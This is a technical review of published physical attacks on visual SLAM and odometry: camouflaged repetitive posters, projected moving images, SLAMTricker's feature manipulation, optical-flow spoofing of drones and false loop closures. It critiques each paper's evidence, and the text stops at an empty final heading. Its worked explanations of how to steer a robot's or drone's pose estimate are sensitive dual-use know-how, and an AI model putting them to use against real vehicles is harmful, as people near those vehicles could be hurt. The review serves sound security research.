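ORB-SLAM finds features with a corner detector called FAST, which accepts a pixel if enough of the pixels around it are clearly brighter or clearly darker. A dark dot on a light background passes easily, even if the same dot appears elsewhere in the image, because FAST measures only contrast. In a regular array, neighboring dots have almost identical surroundings, so their descriptors are almost identical too.

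In a first test, Chen and colleagues put a conspicuous pattern of identical marks at the roadside and drove past it with ORB-SLAM2 running. Features outside the pattern matched correctly between consecutive images, but those inside it did not, even after the team filtered the matches with RANSAC.

ORB-SLAM has other checks, but a fine repeated pattern can get past them. Mur-Artal and colleagues use RANSAC to build the first map, recover from tracking loss and close loops, but ordinary tracking searches around each map point's predicted position. Xu and colleagues give the usual search radius as 15 pixels. If identical marks are 5 pixels apart, about 28 lie within that radius, and only one is the right match. The software also groups matches into 30° bins by how far each feature appears to have rotated, and keeps the three fullest bins. Identical marks have the same orientation, so a wrong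 match tends to land in the same bin as a right one.

Mismatches can also corrupt the map. To create a new map point, ORB-SLAM matches a feature between two keyframes and requires the match to lie near the line that the camera's motion allows. Several marks of a regular pattern can lie near that line. For a camera moving sideways, the computed distance is

$$Z=\frac{f\,b}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ the distance between the two camera positions and $d$ the feature's shift in the image. Suppose a mark really shifts by 20 pixels and its neighbours are 5 pixels away. A match to one neighbour gives 80% of the true distance, and a match to the other gives 133%. ORB-SLAM later deletes points that it can't find again, but a misplaced point may project close to another identical mark and so survive.

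### Scattered errors or steady drift

A mismatch in a regular pattern is off by a whole number $k$ of spacings, or $kp$ pixels for a spacing of $p$. If $k$ is positive as often as negative, the errors of $M$ independent mismatches largely cancel, leaving an average error of about $p\,\sigma_k/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma_k$ is the typical size of $k$. The pose then becomes noisy, or the system has too few good matches and loses tracking.

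If every mismatch is off by the same number $k$ of pattern spacings $p$, the average error is $kp$ however many mismatches there are. A wheel on film can seem to stand still because it turns by exactly one spoke between frames. Likewise, a pattern that shifts by one spacing between two images can seem not to have moved. When such a pattern supplies most of the matches, the system estimates that the camera has stopped while it is still moving. RANSAC does not reject the wrong matches because they are consistent with one another.

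Chen and colleagues report root mean square position errors but not the direction of the error from frame to frame, so their figures don't separate coherent errors from scattered ones. They do describe some coherent errors. On one recording, the car's estimated position stops moving after 35 metres, and in a corridor the software kept placing a moving robot at the same spot. In other tests the system lost tracking, which scattered mismatches could explain.

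### Hiding the pattern in an advertisement

A bare grid of dots would attract attention, so the team trained a neural network to redraw ordinary advertising posters, keeping their large shapes but giving their fine texture the statistics of the dot pattern. The method resembles image style transfer, which can redraw a photograph in the texture of a painting. A second network then uses footage of the target place to adjust the texture so that the poster's features stand out from the rest of the scene.

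The training never runs a SLAM program or measures a pose, so the attack has no equivalent of the endpoint loss used against TartanVO. As a result, the attacker can't choose which direction the pose estimate shifts.

### Edited recordings and the figure of 713%

Chen and colleagues tested five programs. DynaSLAM extends ORB-SLAM2 by filtering out moving objects. Two others, pl-SVO and SVO Pro, combine features with direct comparison of pixel brightness. The table gives the error in metres on public driving recordings, before and after software inserted posters into the frames.

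| Recording | ORB-SLAM2 | DynaSLAM | ORB-SLAM3 | pl-SVO | SVO Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI 07 | 3.31 / 20.39 | 3.25 / 23.20 | 3.37 / 14.50 | 17.62 / 23.21 | 14.77 / 21.82 |
| RobotCar | 12.77 / lost | 9.04 / 19.73 | 8.11 / 15.24 | 15.60 / 22.29 | 18.73 / lost |
| 4Seasons, countryside | 5.27 / 26.03 | 5.63 / 17.29 | 3.22 / 11.59 | 10.17 / lost | 12.49 / lost |
| Complex Urban | 10.73 / 34.94 | 9.28 / 28.35 | 9.30 / 31.05 | 16.47 / 29.30 | 15.90 / 25.15 |
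| 4Seasons, garage | 3.78 / lost | 1.58 / 9.20 | 1.60 / 8.37 | 14.75 / lost | 10.03 / lost |

Chen and colleagues report errors of "up to 713%" in their abstract without saying what the percentage is relative to. The figure matches DynaSLAM on KITTI 07, where the attack raised the error from 3.25 metres to 23.20 metres, a factor of 7.14. The 713% is therefore the attacked error as a percentage of the clean error, and the increase is about 614%. Elsewhere they use percentages for increases, such as a 75% rise in a warehouse.

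The 713% figure is the largest ratio in the tests. The median is 3.2 among the 18 combinations in the table where the system kept tracking. The ratio also depends heavily on the system's error without an attack. On KITTI 07, pl-SVO and DynaSLAM had nearly the same error under attack, but pl-SVO's error was already 17.62 metres without one.

The posters had a surprisingly large effect for their size. Each measured 80 by 80 pixels, or 1.4% of a KITTI image. ORB-SLAM extracts 2,000 features from an image of that size, so an even spread would put about 27 on the poster. If all 27 were wrong by 5 pixels in the same direction, the average over all features would shift by 0.07 pixels. A larger share of the features can fall on the poster where the surroundings are bare, which is how Chen and colleagues explain the high errors in the countryside and the garage. That explanation fits a city recording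 like KITTI 07 less well.

A missed loop closure could account for part of the error there. KITTI 07 contains a loop, and Mur-Artal and colleagues measured an error of 3.36 metres with the loop closed, very close to the errors of the three ORB-based systems without an attack. In their tests on KITTI 09, which involved no attack, ORB-SLAM's error was 8.36 metres with loop closing and 48.77 metres without it, nearly six times as large. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the loop on KITTI 07 closed under attack.

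The editing may also have contributed. The team fitted the posters into the frames with affine transformations, which can stretch and slant a picture but can't make its far edge shrink with distance. A poster inserted this way may not move quite as a real surface would, so its features can distort the motion estimate whatever is printed on it. The team could have measured this effect by inserting an unaltered advertisement in the same way.

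### Posters beside a real road

For the road tests, the team mounted a camera on a BMW X3 and drove routes of 20 to 80 metres past posters on billboards they had built. A precise satellite receiver supplied the true positions. A small wheeled robot made similar runs of 5 to 20 metres indoors. The table gives the range of the ratio of attacked to clean error, and the number of tests out of five in which the attacked system lost tracking.

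| System | Edited recordings | Car | Indoor robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM2 | 3.3–6.2 (2 lost) | 1.3–2.2 (1 lost) | 1.9–2.7 (1 lost) |
| DynaSLAM | 2.2–7.1 (0 lost) | 1.4–2.4 (1 lost) | 2.2–2.9 (1 lost) |
| ORB-SLAM3 | 1.9–5.2 (0 lost) | 1.4–1.8 (0 lost) | 2.2–4.6 (0 lost) |
| pl-SVO | 1.3–1.8 (2 lost) | 1.4–1.8 (1 lost) | 1.5–1.9 (1 lost) |
| SVO Pro | 1.5–1.6 (3 lost) | 1.3–2.1 (0 lost) | 1.3–2.0 (0 lost) |

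On the car, the attack multiplied the error by a median of 1.7. In the city centre, for example, ORB-SLAM3's error rose from 9.92 to 14.22 metres and DynaSLAM's from 8.34 to 20.17 metres. Chen and colleagues note that errors above 13 metres far exceed the width of a lane, about 3.7 metres. The errors without an attack also exceeded it, ranging from 7.20 to 16.84 metres, so none of the five programs could have kept the car in its lane even then. Errors of 7 metres or more within 80 metres of driving suggest a problem with the setup unrelated to the posters, since Mur-Artal and colleagues found errors of typically around 1% of the size of the route on KITTI.

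A second set of car tests, in different weather, light and traffic, shows that the ratio depends heavily on that baseline. With fewer than five moving objects nearby, the posters raised ORB-SLAM3's error from 3.26 to 16.06 metres. With more than ten, they raised it from 13.20 to 14.05 metres. The error with the posters was similar in both cases, but the ratio fell from 4.9 to 1.1.

Without posters, ORB-SLAM3 had an error of 2.59 metres in sunshine and 10.82 metres in light rain. Adding the posters in sunshine raised the error to 9.40 metres, slightly below the error in light rain without them.

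The results also vary a lot between experiments. While testing their own defence, Chen and colleagues repeated the attack in what they describe as the same places. In the parking garage, pl-SVO's error under attack was 4.09 metres in the repeat, compared with 21.51 metres in the main test, where it was 13.32 metres even without posters. They do not report the spread between runs, and a difference this large casts doubt on ratios of 1.3 or 1.5.

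### A robot that steers into a wall

The indoor results are more convincing. Without the attack, the three ORB-based programs had errors of 1.4 to 2.9 metres. Under attack, ORB-SLAM3's error in a corridor rose from 1.52 to 7.02 metres. Its largest error under attack was 19.27 metres, in a corridor less than 3 metres wide.

Chen and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which the robot steered using ORB-SLAM3's pose estimate towards a goal 8.5 metres away along a corridor 2 metres wide. The robot drove straight to the goal when there was no attack. With a poster about 30 centimetres square on a rubbish bin, ORB-SLAM3 mapped the straight corridor as curved, and the robot turned into the wall.

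This is better evidence of physical danger than the closed-loop test of TartanVO, because the pattern was a real object and the robot navigated safely without it. A bend in the map is also a coherent error. However, the team shows one trajectory for each condition and doesn't state how often the robot hit the wall. Repeating the test with an ordinary poster on the bin would show whether the hidden pattern was responsible.

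### Controls and visibility

None of the localization tests included an ordinary textured poster for comparison. The team did change the brightness of randomly chosen pixels in consecutive frames, but ORB-SLAM2 rarely picked these pixels as features, so its map was unaffected. That control rules out scattered noise as an explanation, but it is little evidence about posters, which have many corners that ORB-SLAM2 could pick as features.

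Posters with the hidden pattern but without the adjustment to the scene were a better control. They had only a slight effect on ORB-SLAM3 in the countryside, the warehouse and the garage, which makes it less likely that any busy billboard would do the same damage as the attack. But these posters also had the repeated texture, so repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the attack. The adjustment may work mainly by getting more of the poster's features selected, or it may add a different texture whose effect doesn't depend on repetition. Counting the selected and mismatched features for each kind of poster would distinguish between these explanations.

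Chen and colleagues describe the posters as unnoticeable, but report no test in which people looked for them. Their evidence is the photographs in the paper and the design, which preserves the advertisement's large shapes. A driver might well notice a new billboard on a familiar road even if nothing in the print looked odd.

### What the attacker needs beforehand

The attacker in this scenario knows which SLAM program the victim uses, has the same hardware, and records the target place in advance, at different times and in different weather. The attacker can't see the victim's camera images and doesn't know the internal details of its software. Such preparation is fairly easy against robots that repeat a route through a public building, but harder against a private car, whose route and equipment the attacker would have to learn first.

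The experiments match these assumptions closely, since attacker and victim used the same vehicle platform. Chen and colleagues vary the perspective of the recorded footage to allow for differences in the victim's path, but they give no results for a victim with a different camera or for a street that has changed since the recording. They also acknowledge that a successful attack changes the vehicle's path, and so changes the view the attacker prepared the poster for.

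Knowing the exact program seems less important, because the training targets corners and general image texture, and the attack degraded all five programs to some degree. Xu and colleagues later attacked three of the same programs with a different method. They criticised patches of this kind because the software often discards concentrated features, but they did not repeat the AoR poster tests.

### Ordinary surfaces that repeat

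Ordinary streets are full of repeated texture that nobody designed as an attack, such as fences, brickwork and rows of windows. The original ORB-SLAM still completed ten of the eleven KITTI recordings, failing only on a motorway with few nearby objects to track. Mur-Artal and colleagues acknowledge that methods comparing pixel brightness directly cope better with fine texture such as asphalt.

Frame-to-frame matching can fail on ordinary surfaces when they fill the view. *Monocular Simultaneous Localization and Mapping using Ground Textures* (2023) describes a system with a floor-facing camera. The system drifted by less than 5 centimetres per metre on six textures. Its poor results on others typically came from too few matches between successive images, or from outliers among those matches. The AoR attack involves the same kind of failure, but a roadside poster has to cause it while most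 of the image shows other things.

More often, researchers report that repetition makes place recognition fail. *Early Bird* (2020) found that self-similar walls and ceilings weaken both feature matching and the recognition of earlier places. *Real-Time RGB-D Camera Pose Estimation in Novel Scenes using a Relocalisation Cascade* (2018) uses a staircase and a row of similar red cupboards to illustrate repetition, one of the most common reasons a system fails to recover its position. *UcoSLAM* (2019) describes a phone camera pointed at a repetitive ceiling along four corridors. A system that used only natural features lost tracking and couldn't recover because many frames resembled the wrong part of the building.

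Loop closure can fail even when tracking works. *Challenges of Indoor SLAM* (2023) tested SLAM programs on recordings from a building with several nearly identical floors. On three of the floors, every program kept tracking with minimal drift, but they mistook one floor for another when they looked for loop closures, which displaced the trajectory of an entire floor.

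## Pushing the estimate in a chosen direction

The repetitive posters that Chen and colleagues tested can spoil a pose estimate, but the attacker can't choose the direction of the error. Nemcovsky and colleagues' patches had the same limit, because their losses reward error in any direction. An attacker who wants a drone to descend, or a robot to turn into a particular wall, has to make the false evidence consistent with a single false motion.

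An attacker can push the estimate in a chosen direction by moving part of the scene. When a camera turns left, everything in its image slides right. If most of the scene slides right in front of a camera at rest, the image changes in much the same way. Unlike the posters, which caused wrong matches, this attack lets the software match features correctly, but on a moving surface that it wrongly treats as fixed. A vehicle that steers by the estimate moves in the opposite direction to the error, so a drone whose estimated height is too high flies down.

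### When moving features outnumber fixed ones

Suppose a camera is standing still, a frame has 100 correct matches, and an attacker makes 40 of the matched features slide 5 pixels to the right. Some of RANSAC's random samples come entirely from the 60 fixed features and imply that the camera hasn't moved. Others come entirely from the 40 sliding features and imply that it has turned left, by about 0.4° for a focal length of 700 pixels. Because 60 features support no motion and only 40 support the turn, RANSAC discards the sliding features and correctly estimates that the camera hasn't moved.

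If 60 of the 100 features slide, most matches fit the false turn, so RANSAC keeps those 60 and discards the 40 correct ones. A plain average over all the matches would give a shift of 2 pixels when 40 features slide and 3 pixels when 60 do. Outlier rejection reduces the 2-pixel shift to 0 but increases the 3-pixel shift to the full 5.

The attacker can sometimes succeed by controlling fewer than half of all matches. If blur and passing traffic have already made 20 of the 100 matches useless, 41 sliding features outnumber the 39 fixed ones that remain. The attacker needs even fewer when the scene includes a blank wall or an empty road.

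ORB-SLAM's ordinary tracking, which doesn't use RANSAC, limits the influence of large errors and drops matches that disagree strongly with the rest. To see how this responds, reduce the pose to a single number $u$, the image shift that the estimated motion would cause. Let each match pull on $u$ in proportion to its error, up to a limit of 2.5 pixels, and let the software drop any match that is still off by more than that. With 40 features sliding by 5 pixels, the pulls balance when

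$$60\,u=40\times 2.5,\qquad u\approx 1.7\ \text{pixels}.$$

The sliding features are then about 3.3 pixels off, so the software drops them and the estimate returns to zero. With 60 sliding, $u$ first settles at 3.3 pixels, the software drops the fixed features, and the estimate moves to 5. Smaller shifts give a different result:

| Slide of the moving features | Final estimate, 40 of 100 moving | Final estimate, 60 of 100 moving |
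|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.8 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| 4 pixels | 1.6 pixels | 2.4 pixels |
| 5 pixels | 0 pixels | 5 pixels |

When features shift by less than about 4 pixels, no match exceeds the limit and the estimate is the average of all matches. A minority of moving features can therefore bias the pose slightly, but not for long. Tracking compares each frame with a fixed map, so a steady slide adds up until the software drops the moving features. If the moving features are the majority, they gain full control of the estimate at that point instead.

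The sliding features must also fit a motion that a camera could make. A uniform slide fits both a small rotation and a sideways movement past a flat surface, and which one the system estimates depends on other clues in the image. An attacker can therefore control whether the estimated motion is to the left or right more reliably than whether it is a rotation or a sideways movement.

### Drones that follow a pattern on the floor

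The simplest target for this kind of attack is the optical-flow system that many drones use to hold their position with a small ground-facing camera. It has no map and, in its basic form, no outlier rejection. The software assumes that the ground is still, so it treats any shift in the image as the drone drifting and corrects for it. Brighente explains in *Drones Security and Privacy* that the common Lucas-Kanade method tracks corners on the ground and averages their displacements, so the drone follows features that move.

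How fast it follows depends on the share of features that move. Let a fraction $m$ of the tracked features move across the ground at speed $w$ while the drone flies in the same direction at speed $v$. Relative to the drone, the moving features travel at $w-v$ and the fixed ones at $-v$. The controller stops correcting when the average is zero:

$$m(w-v)+(1-m)(-v)=0,\qquad v=mw.$$

Because the software averages the motion of the features, the drone drifts at 40% of their speed when 40% of them are moving. If it used RANSAC instead, 40% would have no effect, but 60% would make the drone drift at the features' full speed.

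In *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the attack in simulation and on two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and an ArduCopter. They call the altered surroundings an "implicit control channel" because the attacker influences the flight without a radio link to the drone. This is direct evidence of control over a real aircraft, but the attack targeted a sensor that stabilizes hovering, not a SLAM system. They proposed RANSAC and a more robust weighted version of it as defences.

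In 2024, Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found in *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* that the existing defensive filters assume an attacker can alter only part of the camera's view, which leaves them vulnerable when false images fill all of it. Nobody had demonstrated such a full-view attack in a physical test, and Kim and colleagues treat it as a worst case. They also found that the developers of ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, the most popular open-source control programs for such vehicles, had not adopted the filters.

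Developers told Kim and colleagues that they considered sensor attacks impractical, and they had some reason to. The team studied twelve attacks on several kinds of sensor and at first failed to reproduce six of them. Each attack depended on an average of 4.4 conditions in the drone's hardware, software or surroundings, many of which the original papers had not reported. Once the team met those conditions, eleven of the twelve attacks worked. A demonstration on two drones from the early 2010s therefore doesn't show how a current drone would respond.

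### A moving picture in front of ORB-SLAM3

A SLAM system is harder to steer because the moving content has to enter its map and stay consistent with it. Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on ORB-SLAM3 in a work-in-progress paper, *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*. They showed a high-contrast video whose content moves steadily in one direction, first to a simulated camera and then to a real one facing a projection screen.

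In the first set of tests, the camera stood still for 30 seconds, so any movement in the estimate was an error. The largest shift was 252 metres, which occurred with the real camera in a dark room. The table gives the shifts for one of the patterns, and its results for the real camera are from the daytime tests. The last column is the real camera's shift multiplied by the camera's distance from the screen.

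| Distance to screen | Shift, simulated camera | Shift, real camera | Real shift × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 124.7 m | 231.1 m | 185 |
| 0.9 m | 114.9 m | 204.1 m | 184 |
| 1.0 m | 96.8 m | 199.8 m | 200 |
| 1.1 m | 81.0 m | 176.9 m | 195 |
| 1.2 m | 12.7 m (lost tracking) | 162.2 m | 195 |
| 1.3 m | 18.3 m (lost tracking) | 152.3 m | 198 |

Ebine and colleagues attribute the smaller shifts at longer distances to the screen filling less of the view. The last column suggests another explanation. If the software had the true distance to the screen, content sliding across it at a given speed should shift the estimate by the same number of metres at every distance. With a single camera, the software's unit of length is arbitrary. If it based that unit on the distance to the screen, the shift would be inversely proportional to that distance, which closely fits the real camera's results.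 The paper doesn't state whether ORB-SLAM3 used the camera's depth data. If it didn't, the reported 252 metres are arbitrary units, and the useful finding is that the estimate moved a long way while the camera stood still.

The team also suggests that the attack weakens when the screen fills less than about half the view. The evidence for that threshold comes mainly from one pattern in simulation, which caused tracking loss at 46% coverage. Another pattern still shifted the estimate by 92.6 metres at the same coverage. Tracking loss also explains the small values in the table, because the estimate stops moving when tracking stops, so those values aren't evidence that the system used the rest of the scene to hold its position.

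A checkerboard, which the team included for comparison, didn't work. ORB-SLAM3 usually failed to start, and when it did, the shift was at most half a metre. The corner detector found no usable corners in the video. Distinctive features mattered with the posters too, but for the opposite reason, because here the attacker needs the matching to succeed. Extra corners made little difference beyond a certain number. The most feature-rich pattern had about seven times as many corners as the third pattern, but the two caused similar shifts in most tests, probably because ORB-SLAM3 keeps only a limited number of features per image.

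### From a false height to a falling drone

Ebine and colleagues then used the estimate to steer a simulated drone through a warehouse towards a screen, along a planned path three metres above the floor. The content on the screen moved downwards, which should raise the estimated position and make the drone descend. The drone did descend, and larger screens made it deviate further. With the largest screen, 9 metres high and 12 metres wide, it ended up about 70 metres below its starting point according to the results, or about 60 metres according to the paper's conclusion.

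The drone had started on the floor, so the simulation evidently let it fall through. A real drone would have hit the floor after about three metres, and the remaining distance only shows that the controller kept following the false estimate. The simulation also used a simplified flight model and a path-following program that Ebine and colleagues say is not widely used. Even without an attack, the true path was several metres above the estimated one, which is a large error for a path three metres above the floor but far smaller than the error under attack.

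This closed-loop test is the clearest evidence that moving content can steer a SLAM-guided vehicle in a direction chosen in advance. It covers only one direction, although the paper describes the attack as working in any direction. The results from the fixed-camera tests give the length of the shift but not its direction.

Zhang and Mori's moving patch applies the same principle to a smaller part of the scene. They don't state in their summary whether the error was in the direction predicted by the content's movement. The demonstration therefore shows that the patch disrupts the estimate, and the design could plausibly also control the direction of the error.

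### Searching a route for weak moments

A screen that fills half the view is conspicuous and seldom practical outdoors. In SLAMTricker, an attack Xu and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker instead records the victim's route in advance and searches the footage for moments when a small change would affect most of the features.

The search measures how tightly the map points cluster in each frame. For a map point that projects to $m_i$ in the image, the software counts the neighbours within a distance $\tau$, then calculates the share of the frame's $n$ points that have at least $\gamma$ neighbours:

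$$d_i=\left|\{\,j\ne i:\ \|m_i-m_j\|\le\tau\,\}\right|,\qquad R=\frac{\left|\{\,i:\ d_i\ge\gamma\,\}\right|}{n}.$$

Altering a single object can affect a whole cluster of points, so a frame with a high $R$ needs few alterations. If 60 of 100 map points lie on one shop sign, an attacker who controls what the camera sees there controls the majority of the points, although the sign may fill only a small part of the image. If the 100 points are spread evenly across the street, altering one object is not enough. Xu and colleagues consider scenes with scattered features unsuitable for all four of their attacks.

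To push the pose, the attack searches for frames where $R$ is above 0.6 and the gap between keyframes is long. The paper's text requires both conditions, but its pseudocode accepts either one. Under the pseudocode, a scene with scattered features would pass if the gap were long, even though it would not give the attacker a majority of the features.

The next step is an optimization. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for the smallest set $S$ of altered features that makes the pose calculation $G$ return a chosen false pose $p'$:

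$$\min_S |S|\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(S)=p'.$$

ORB-SLAM provides no gradient for this, so Xu and colleagues solve a geometric problem instead. Their algorithm picks the dense clusters, merges those that overlap, and calculates positions for false features that should pass the software's matching checks. To push the estimate, it makes the shift as large as the matching search allows. The attacker can therefore choose a direction, but the algorithm never calculates the resulting pose and does not ensure that the estimate reaches $p'$.

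### Why a red light exposes a car

Local mapping can correct tracking errors, but it runs only when a new keyframe arrives, and the software creates keyframes when the view has changed enough. The view from a car waiting at a red light barely changes, so the correction may not come for a long time. Xu and colleagues put a typical red light at 60 to 90 seconds, or 600 to 900 frames at KITTI's ten images a second.

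If most of the features slide by half a pixel per frame, they move 300 pixels in 600 frames, about a quarter of the width of a KITTI image. No single step looks implausible, because the software searches for each map point near the position predicted from the latest pose, and that prediction moves with the error. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a 300-pixel slide corresponds to a 23° turn or, if it is treated as movement past a surface ten metres away, to about 4.3 metres of sideways motion. The estimate might not drift that far, because a large enough change in the tracked features would trigger a new keyframe. But even a heading error of a few degrees would remain when the light turned green and would displace the rest of the estimated route.

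If only a minority of the features slide, the attacker gains nothing more from the long wait. In the example where 40 of 100 features move half a pixel per frame, the software would start dropping the sliding features after about nine frames.

Xu and colleagues first tested the idea on a recording of a car that waits at a junction and then turns right. They shifted a random subset of the features extracted from the frames slightly to the right for 50 consecutive frames, or five seconds, and the estimated trajectory departed clearly from the true one. They don't give the size of the subset, so the test doesn't show what share of the features the attack needs to shift.

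### Four ways to use the access

SLAMTricker has four aims, one of which is to push the pose estimate. It pursues two of them by exploiting tracking, one by exploiting local mapping and one by exploiting loop closing. Xu and colleagues illustrate all four on public recordings.

| Aim | Part of the system | What changes in the scene | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose deviation | Tracking | Most matched features shift the same way | A patterned truck moves slowly in front of a waiting car, whose estimated position drifts |
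| Forced relocalization | Tracking | An object hides features | On a motorway, one object hides 7 of the 16 usable matches |
| Map-point manipulation | Local mapping | Stable features disappear, or false ones appear | A white van reduces the map points in a keyframe from 56 to 21 |
| False loop closure | Loop closing | Two places gain similar features | At a junction, the estimate jumps to a place the car passed earlier |

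The four attacks give the attacker different degrees of control over the estimated position. Pose deviation lets the attacker choose a direction. A false loop closure gives the most precise control because the estimate jumps to a known place, but that place must already be in the map. In a preliminary test of false loop closure, the team reused conspicuous patches from *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of sensor attacks on robots, and then looked for places already similar enough to need less alteration. Forced relocalization lets the attacker control when the system fails, but not the false position. The robot may slow down or stop while it searches for its position. Map-point manipulation mainly weakens later stages, for example by preventing a genuine loop closure.

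The relocalization example also shows how much these attacks depend on the scene. It comes from KITTI 01, the motorway recording on which the original ORB-SLAM failed without any attack. The chosen frame had only 16 usable matches, and the object reduced them to nine, which was too few to continue. Hiding seven matches would make no difference in a frame with several hundred.

The pose-deviation example lacks a comparison with an ordinary truck, which would show how much the special pattern adds to the error. A large truck pulling slowly across a waiting car's view can move most of the visible features with or without the pattern. If the pattern adds little, the result mainly reflects the known difficulty of handling large moving objects, and such errors could also happen without an attacker.

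### Success rates and transfer

Xu and colleagues ran each attack 20 times on recordings from the KITTI, 4Seasons, EuRoC and TUM datasets. They show the success rates in bar charts without stating the values, and they don't report displacement in metres or define how large a deviation counts as a success. The rates are also imprecise with only 20 runs. Sixteen successes, for example, would be compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 94%.

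Pose deviation succeeded at similar rates in all four collections of recordings, and more often where the map points were more concentrated. Map-point manipulation had high success rates in all four. The success of forced relocalization varied between collections. It was easy in EuRoC, a dark hall with most of its map points on bright windows, because covering a few windows was enough. False loop closures were hard to produce in EuRoC and TUM, which were each recorded in a single hall with few pairs of similar places.

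Xu and colleagues attacked ORB-SLAM2, DynaSLAM and ORB-SLAM3. These systems are closely related and use the same search radius for matching, so success on all three is weak evidence about other designs. DynaSLAM filters out moving objects and should therefore remove a truck driving across the view, but Xu and colleagues don't explain how the pose-deviation attack gets past that filter. They acknowledge that they tested only systems with sparse features and leave dense and neural SLAM to future work.

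### A robot that hits the wall

The team's physical tests used a wheeled robot running ORB-SLAM3 on images from a GoPro camera. In the pose-deviation test, the robot drove slowly towards a wall in a room and turned right. A picture projected on the wall stayed still at first, so its features entered the map. The picture then moved to the right, and the robot's estimated position shifted sideways. When the robot tried to return to its starting position, it hit the wall on its left.

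Of the attacks in this group, this one gives the strongest physical evidence that a SLAM system can be steered. The pattern was real light on a real wall, the robot used the estimate to navigate, and the error followed from the direction the picture moved. However, the team reports only this one direction. A simple test of control would have been to move the picture to the left and check whether the robot went wrong on the other side.

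In a corridor, a second robot carrying white paper overtook the first robot and blocked most of the first robot's view. Fewer than ten map points remained, and the first robot took about 12 seconds to recover its position. In a laboratory with white walls, new objects that appeared between the robot's first and second passes prevented it from closing a genuine loop. In a corridor with two similar stretches, matching boards made the software place the robot in the first stretch when it had reached the second.

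Xu and colleagues also varied the image resolution, the speed, the route and the presence of a walking person, repeating each condition 20 times. Pose deviation remained effective throughout. The team explains that it depends on the share of map points the attacker controls, not their number, as expected from the majority argument. Forced relocalization became easier when lower resolution or higher speed left fewer map points.

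The speed tests provide less evidence than the others. The team drove the robot slowly and then skipped frames in the recorded video to imitate two and three times the speed. The estimate could not influence the robot's path in these runs, and the video lacked the motion blur of faster driving.

All of this assumes that the attacker knows the route. Xu and colleagues expect the attack to weaken if the victim strays far from that route. A cleaning robot that covers the same corridor every night fits the assumption better than a private car. They also haven't tested the attack in strong sunlight, rain or crowds.

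### Compared with posters and infrared light

Xu and colleagues state that SLAMTricker significantly outperforms existing attacks in feasibility, transferability and success rate. The comparison with Chen and colleagues' posters is an argument about design. Posters hide mismatched features in a picture, but whoever makes them can't choose where those features go, so the posters can't shift the pose in a chosen direction. The distinction is fair, but no experiment ran both attacks on the same route, and Chen and colleagues report errors in metres while Xu and colleagues report success rates. The evidence for the posters is also broader in one respect, because Chen and colleagues tested them on five programs, including two that partly rely on comparing pixel brightness directly.

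In *I Can See the Light* (2021), Wang, Yao and colleagues described an earlier attack that used infrared light, which people can't see, because a human driver could notice a visible fake object and take over. The infrared pattern can create false objects in the camera image and cause errors in SLAM. The attack works only on cameras that register infrared. As *Invisible Reflections* (2024) explains, commercial cameras typically have a filter that blocks infrared, but some autonomous vehicles use cameras without one to see better in the dark.

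According to Xu and colleagues, the infrared attack used dozens of lights in a car park and produced discontinuous, uneven trajectories. These trajectories show that the lights disrupted the estimate, but not that they steered it. Steering would require an error that grows steadily in one direction.

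## False recognition of a place already visited

Loop closing removes drift that has accumulated over a long route, so it can shift the pose estimate a long way in a single correction. If the software wrongly matches a new place to one already visited, it applies such a correction to a trajectory that was right. An attacker who slides features across the view has to build up the same error frame by frame.

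### How a recognized place corrects the trajectory

The software first searches its stored keyframes for one that resembles the current image. ORB-SLAM compares counts of visual words, while other systems use a neural network that reduces each image to one descriptor. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition* (2025) studies attacks on such networks and treats loop closure as one of the networks' uses. *Self-Supervised Domain Calibration and Uncertainty Estimation for Place Recognition* (2022) explains that this search is only a first filter before the system matches individual features, which takes more computation.

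In the second step, the software matches features between the two images and looks for a single camera motion that explains enough of the matches. If it finds one, it adds that motion, $Z_{ij}$, as a constraint between the old pose $C_i$ and the current pose $C_j$. The poses and constraints together form a pose graph. The last step adjusts all the poses to fit the constraints as well as possible:

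$$\min_{C_0,\dots,C_n}\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left\|e\left(C_{k-1}^{-1}C_k,\,T_k\right)\right\|^2+\sum_{(i,j)}\left\|e\left(C_i^{-1}C_j,\,Z_{ij}\right)\right\|^2 .$$

Here $e$ is the difference between a motion in the adjusted trajectory and the measured motion, divided by the measurement's standard deviation. The first sum keeps the trajectory close to the odometry, and the second pulls together positions recognized as the same place.

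### One false constraint among six poses

Suppose a robot drives five metres along a straight corridor and records a pose every metre. Its odometry is exact, but the software assigns each step a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A false loop with the same standard deviation then places pose 4 at pose 1.

The loop measurement differs from the odometry by three metres. The closed path between the two poses consists of four measurements, the three odometry steps and the loop. All four have the same uncertainty, so the best fit divides the difference equally and changes each by 0.75 metres.

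| Pose | True position | Position after the false loop | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 | 1 m | 1 m | 0 m |
| 2 | 2 m | 1.25 m | 0.75 m |
| 3 | 3 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 4 | 4 m | 1.75 m | 2.25 m |
| 5 | 5 m | 2.75 m | 2.25 m |

Pose 5 is not part of the false loop, but it and every later pose move with pose 4. The minimized sum rises from 0 to 225, because each of the four measurements is now 7.5 standard deviations off. Some defences use this rise to detect a false loop.

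On a longer route, the optimizer can also bend the trajectory. For example, a straight road might be measured as 100 one-metre steps, with a standard deviation of 1° for each change of heading, and a false loop might join the last pose to the first. Shortening the steps adds about 9,900 to the minimized sum. Turning 3.6° at every step adds about 1,300 and bends the trajectory into a circle 32 metres across. The circle fits the measurements better, but the optimizer may not reach it if it starts from the straight line.

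A constant heading error of 0.01° per metre took a kilometre to displace the estimate by 87 metres, but a false loop closure can make it jump that far in one correction. A simple speed limit on the estimate would block this jump, since no car moves 87 metres between two frames, but it would also block the jumps that true loop closures cause. A later true closure usually repairs drift, but after a false closure it conflicts with a constraint already in the graph.

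### Making two places look alike

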